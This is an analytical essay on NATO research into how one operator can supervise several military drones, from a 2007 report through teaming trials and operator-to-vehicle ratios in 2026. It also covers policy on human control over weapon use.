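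Draper and colleagues give no figures for the improvement, and success in a simulation is weak evidence of success against an enemy who uses jamming and decoys. According to the NATO Science and Technology Organization's notes, there was also virtually no research on how operators interact with autonomous swarms, and researchers still had to find a way to help operators understand what a swarm was doing and why. This opacity is particularly hard to overcome because a swarm may have no overall plan for the display to show.

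Draper and colleagues' swarm example also fits badly with their own rule about targets. In it, drones loiter over enemy territory and destroy any missile batteries they find, within the responsibility the operator has given them. Yet in their last chapter they say a person must make the final decision to engage. Even if sending the swarm counts as that decision, the operator made it without seeing the target, and the reason for involving a person was to have somebody check for civilians.

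The report's advice on command decisions contains a similar conflict. Draper and colleagues recommend high levels of automation for rigid tasks with little chance of failure, and advise against them in changeable settings such as command and control. In those settings, they want software that lets operators test its advice. For example, an operator could raise the estimated range of the missiles from 20 to 25 kilometres and see whether the proposed detour was still safe. But they also foresee one person supervising several vehicles that make "higher-order decisions" independently of the operator and of any prior plan. The supervisor would have to judge these decisions quickly and overrule the bad ones.

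The supervisor may not have time for that. If each of four drones makes one such decision every five minutes, and each decision takes a minute to judge, the judging alone takes 48 minutes of every hour, or 80% of the supervisor's time. In the missile experiment, performance fell once people were busy about 70% of the time. A supervisor who falls behind will let some decisions go ahead without reviewing them, and the drones making those decisions will in effect be autonomous, whatever their official setting.

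The two positions are easier to reconcile if the vehicles can decide for themselves about routes, fuel and cameras but always need permission to use weapons. Some routing decisions would still be serious, because a detour can take a drone away from troops who depend on it. But this division would free the supervisor from judging most of the small decisions, and PACT and Playbook both allow it.

Although there was no integrated theory, Draper and colleagues were encouraged by the vehicles already in service. The report's survey of theoretical frameworks found that they had much in common, including control theory, task hierarchies and general design guidelines. Mathematical analysis was one of the things they did not share. A designer could use these frameworks to list every possible setting for the missile battery, but would still have to guess whether to give the operator one minute or three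 to refuse the detour.

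## What was tried and learned after the report, 2008–2026

A second NATO task group, HFM-170, worked from 2008 to 2011 on how one operator could supervise several vehicles. Draper and van Breda write that the group "directly leveraged" the 2007 report. The earlier group had mostly reviewed existing research, whereas HFM-170 ran fifteen technology demonstrations.

In May 2012 the group brought thirteen working demonstrators to a hall in Prague, where about 50 invited researchers tried them out in small groups. Hendrik-Jan van Veen of the Dutch research organisation TNO evaluated the workshop in NATO's *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems Methodologies and Human-Robot Interface Technologies* (2012). He called the idea of putting the demonstrators side by side "brilliant", though he was also on the programme committee.

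Van Veen criticized the demonstrators for all taking the point of view of an operator at a control station and dealing only with positioning vehicles or observing things. He wanted research on operators who supervise vehicles that use weapons or designate targets. He also asked what would help a person in charge of a driverless fuel convoy, or soldiers who come across drones supervised by someone elsewhere. The 2007 report's firmest advice was about lethal force, but five years later no demonstrator had been built to test it.

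### Helicopters, robots and handovers

Axel Schulte's group, at the German armed forces' university in Munich, put the artificial cognitive unit into a helicopter simulator. The commander of a transport helicopter had three drones to scout the route and the landing sites. Because each drone carried its own cognitive unit, the commander could tell it to scout a landing site without entering every waypoint. The commander could control three drones only because a second pilot flew the helicopter, so a crew of two was running four aircraft.

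Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, of the US Army Research Laboratory, had people run simulated reconnaissance missions with four or eight robots. Some had help from RoboLeader, a software agent that found new routes when something blocked a robot's way. With eight robots, people found significantly fewer targets and had worse situation awareness than with four. RoboLeader shortened the missions by about 13%, but people who had it didn't find significantly more targets.

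The software had taken over the route planning, but the operator still had to look at the pictures. This fits the earlier finding that a demanding camera task can occupy an operator even with only one drone, and it suggests that better autopilots alone won't improve surveillance much.

A Canadian demonstration, CAN-1, dealt with handing an aircraft from one crew to another. *Landmark Exchange of UAS Control Between Airborne Crews* (Simpson, 2023) reports a later trial by the British defence company QinetiQ, in which two Royal Navy helicopter crews exchanged control of a drone in flight. According to QinetiQ, the crews used ordinary commercial tablets and radios after a short training programme.

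The 2007 report predicted that stations with more control over a vehicle would need more expensive equipment and more specialized training. The helicopter crews could manage with tablets because they gave the drone mission instructions and left the flying to its software. The exchange showed that control could pass between them, but this is a company's account of its own product. It also doesn't show whether the receiving crew understood the situation during the first five minutes, when the air traffic controllers in the old laboratory study did worst.

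Morton's *HRI Literature Review* (2012), written for the Canadian defence department, concluded that nobody had yet achieved the goal of one operator controlling several robots in military applications.

### From supervising to teaming

Van Veen concluded from Prague that engineers needed models to help them decide how to divide tasks between people and machines, and that operators needed the same help during missions. He also thought researchers should pay less attention to supervising uninhabited vehicles and more to "reciprocal interaction" between people and automation in general.

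In a reciprocal arrangement, the machine also provides information without being asked. For example, a drone's software might warn that its position estimate is no longer reliable, and the operator might answer that the pictures matter more than arriving on time. Van Veen still wanted "user sovereignty", meaning that the user would have the last word.

NATO came to call this human-autonomy teaming, which means designing autonomous systems to work with people as interdependent partners. *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a NASA update for NATO working group HFM-247, explains that if the automation communicates in terms of goals and gives reasons for its recommendations, people can trust it more when it deserves trust and less when it doesn't. They can then concentrate their supervision where it is needed.

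If a drone recommends turning back and its display shows only "return to base", the operator must either accept the advice or check everything. If the display adds "fuel will run out 20 kilometres short, assuming the current headwind", the operator can check the wind. Showing the reason is a remedy for opacity, one of the four faults the 2007 report describes, but a clear reason can still rest on a bad assumption.

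In 2018 NATO held a symposium on human-autonomy teaming, HFM-300. Robert Taylor, who had helped write the 2007 report and had proposed the PACT contracts, evaluated the symposium. Chen and Schulte (2021), in *Special issue on "Human-Autonomy Teaming in Military Contexts"*, write that armed forces were increasingly putting artificial intelligence into systems that people use on missions, both on and off the battlefield.

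The 2007 report deserves only part of the credit for this later work. HFM-170, a later group, acknowledged the report's influence. People also carried ideas from one project to the next. Draper chaired the Prague workshop, Schulte helped organise it, and Christopher Miller gave a keynote. But van Veen traces the community back to conferences on the "Human-Electronic Crew" that began in 1988, so the report was itself part of an older line of work. The QinetiQ handover resembles what the report describes, but any company selling drones to several users would have had reason to try it anyway.

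### The dispute over "teammates"

Critics object that the word "teammate" leads people to expect too much of robots. A human teammate knows what the team is for, notices when a colleague is struggling, and can be blamed for letting the others down. In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass of Stanford University argued that robots lacked qualities people expect of teammates, and that researchers should look for other models of how people and robots could work together.

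A drone operator who thinks of the software as a colleague may assume that it would warn of a school next to the target, when its designers never gave it any way to recognize schools. Calling the software a colleague also makes it easier to say, after a bad strike, that "the team" got it wrong, although only people can answer to a court. The panel summary *Navigating The Advent Of Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) records that Peter Hancock, an American human factors researcher, doubted whether such teaming was advisable at all, since it might dehumanize people or lead them to demote themselves voluntarily.

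The usual reply is that teaming describes how the work is organised. In 2004, Gary Klein and colleagues listed what a machine would need to be a "team player", including being predictable, accepting direction, and making its status and intentions clear. A machine can have these properties without loyalty or conscience. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) adds that people may experience autonomy differently from ordinary automation, and that this may affect how well they work with it. If so, researchers need to study that experience, whatever they call it.

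The reply is a better defense of the research than of the word "teammate." A designer can make a drone explain its detours without calling it a teammate, and operators who have never read the research will take the word in its everyday sense. The 2007 report's term "delegation" has a milder form of the same problem. It compares the machine to a subordinate, but everyone knows that an officer who delegates remains accountable.

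### How many vehicles one person runs now

The ratios people quote in 2026 range from two operators per vehicle to one per hundred vehicles. Most of the difference comes from what the vehicles do and which people are counted.

The American Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, normally flies with a pilot and a sensor operator, so the ratio is still two operators to one aircraft. Most small attack drones in Ukraine have one pilot each, who steers by video and often has colleagues nearby to prepare the drone or navigate. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025 with 117 drones hidden in lorries, President Volodymyr Zelensky said a corresponding number of operators had taken part.

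Some Ukrainian units have begun to use fewer people per drone. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, typically with one scouting drone and two carrying small bombs. Each mission took three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of nine, which cut the number of people per drone from three to one. Counting only the operator would make the same mission look far more impressive, at one person for three drones.

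Trials with larger aircraft have gone further. Boeing announced in June 2025 that an operator aboard an Australian E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft had controlled two of its MQ-28 drones in flight, along with a simulated third. The US Air Force had already assumed two such drones per fighter in its 2023 planning. Unmanned Systems Technology's *UK's First Manned-Unmanned Teaming Demonstration with Jet Aircraft* (2024) describes a British trial in which a crewed aircraft directed one real Banshee jet drone and several simulated ones. Simulated drones are useful for testing messages and coordination, but they can't crash or lose their engines, so they add little to the evidence on workload.

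The Banshee flew at 350 knots, or about 10.8 kilometres a minute, which makes slow supervision much riskier. In the earlier missile battery example, the drone waited a minute for its operator's veto and still turned with 9.6 kilometres to spare. At the Banshee's speed, it would have had only 1.2 kilometres left. Designers will therefore want to give faster drones more freedom to choose their own routes, whatever the operator's workload.

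The largest number comes from American field exercises in mock towns. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commander used a virtual reality interface to select a "play" and adjust it slightly. Smart Information Flow Technologies, where Miller works, developed the interface. This is the best evidence that an idea in the 2007 report led to something that works, because Miller's Playbook and the exercises share a method and a company.

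Plays make such numbers possible because a commander can give one order to many vehicles. At ten seconds per order, ordering 100 vehicles individually would take almost 17 minutes, but addressing them in five groups would take less than a minute.

Julie Adams, the Oregon State University roboticist who studied the commanders, said their estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they still completed the missions. Such brief overload may be harmless in a field exercise but could matter in combat, where the enemy chooses when to attack. The ratio of one commander to 100 vehicles also leaves out the people who launch, recover and repair the vehicles. If 20 people did that work, the force would need 21 people per 100 vehicles.

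| Case | People counted | Vehicles | People per vehicle | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | 2 flying crew | 1 | 2 | Normal service |
| Ukrainian raid, June 2025 | 117 operators | 117 | 1 | Combat, government statement |
| Ukrainian group with Swarmer | 3 crew | 3 | 1 | Combat, newspaper report |
| Wedgetail and MQ-28 | 1 operator | 2 real, 1 simulated | 1/2, counting real drones | Trial, company statement |
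| American swarm exercises | 1 commander | about 100 | 1/100 | Field research |

All three combat cases used at least one person per vehicle, counting the whole flying crew. The Ukrainian group still needed only a third of the usual number of people, which helps an army short of soldiers.

### Adjusting authority during a mission

Researchers are still looking for the models that van Veen asked for in Prague. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) propose levels of automation and "team design patterns" (reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide their work) as a shared language for designers. They want teams to be able to reallocate tasks and control as circumstances change, without losing safety or accountability. Unlike a single level of automation, a pattern can show who does which task.

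*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* introduces STAR-SKY, a simulation for testing when a machine's authority should go up or down. The question is how to change that authority while keeping "meaningful human control". Roughly, this means that a person understands what the system is doing well enough to direct it and can intervene in time. The relevant factors include workload, fatigue, trust and situation awareness, all of which the 2007 report discussed. So far the experimenters have initial benchmark data from a pilot study.

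A rule that gives the machine more authority when the operator is overloaded does so when the operator is least able to check it. That would be reasonable for a detour around a storm, but for weapons it would remove the human decision during the most confusing part of a battle.

### Who decides to fire

Air Chief Marshal Burridge's prediction that international law would not allow battles fought by armed drones from ten time zones away was wrong. His own service, the Royal Air Force, began flying Reapers over Afghanistan from a base in Nevada in 2007. They did only surveillance at first but carried weapons from 2008. The force opened a second control site in Lincolnshire in 2013. Remote strikes became routine for several countries. Lawyers have argued a great deal about whom these drones may attack and in which countries, but distance between crew and target has not made a strike unlawful.

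Draper and colleagues' rule that a person should make the final decision to engage has been adopted less consistently. American policy does not require it for every target. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". With some weapons, a person may exercise that judgement when activating the weapon, which may then select targets itself. Most new weapons of that kind need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. British policy since 2022 has similarly ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", though what counts as appropriate is open to argument.

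In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a United Nations resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons, while three voted against it and 15 abstained. A separate group of government experts in Geneva had until 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Its 2025 draft also used the words "context-appropriate".

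A strict rule that a person must check each target before approving an attack would limit the operator/vehicle ratio more than any interface could. If a proper check takes one minute, one person can approve ten attacks in ten minutes. If 100 armed drones each found a target in that time, 90 would have to wait. An armed force that wants one person to command a large armed swarm must accept long delays, add people to check targets, or let someone approve groups of attacks without seeing each target.

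Jamming also makes the rule harder to follow. The first version of the Pentagon's directive, in 2012, barred semi-autonomous weapons on uninhabited vehicles from selecting targets after the link failed unless an authorized operator had already chosen them. In Ukraine, both sides jam radio links so heavily that some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long. Others let the pilot mark a target on the video and then steer themselves over the last few hundred metres. The pilot still chooses the target, but can't call the drone off if a civilian walks up to the target after the link fails.
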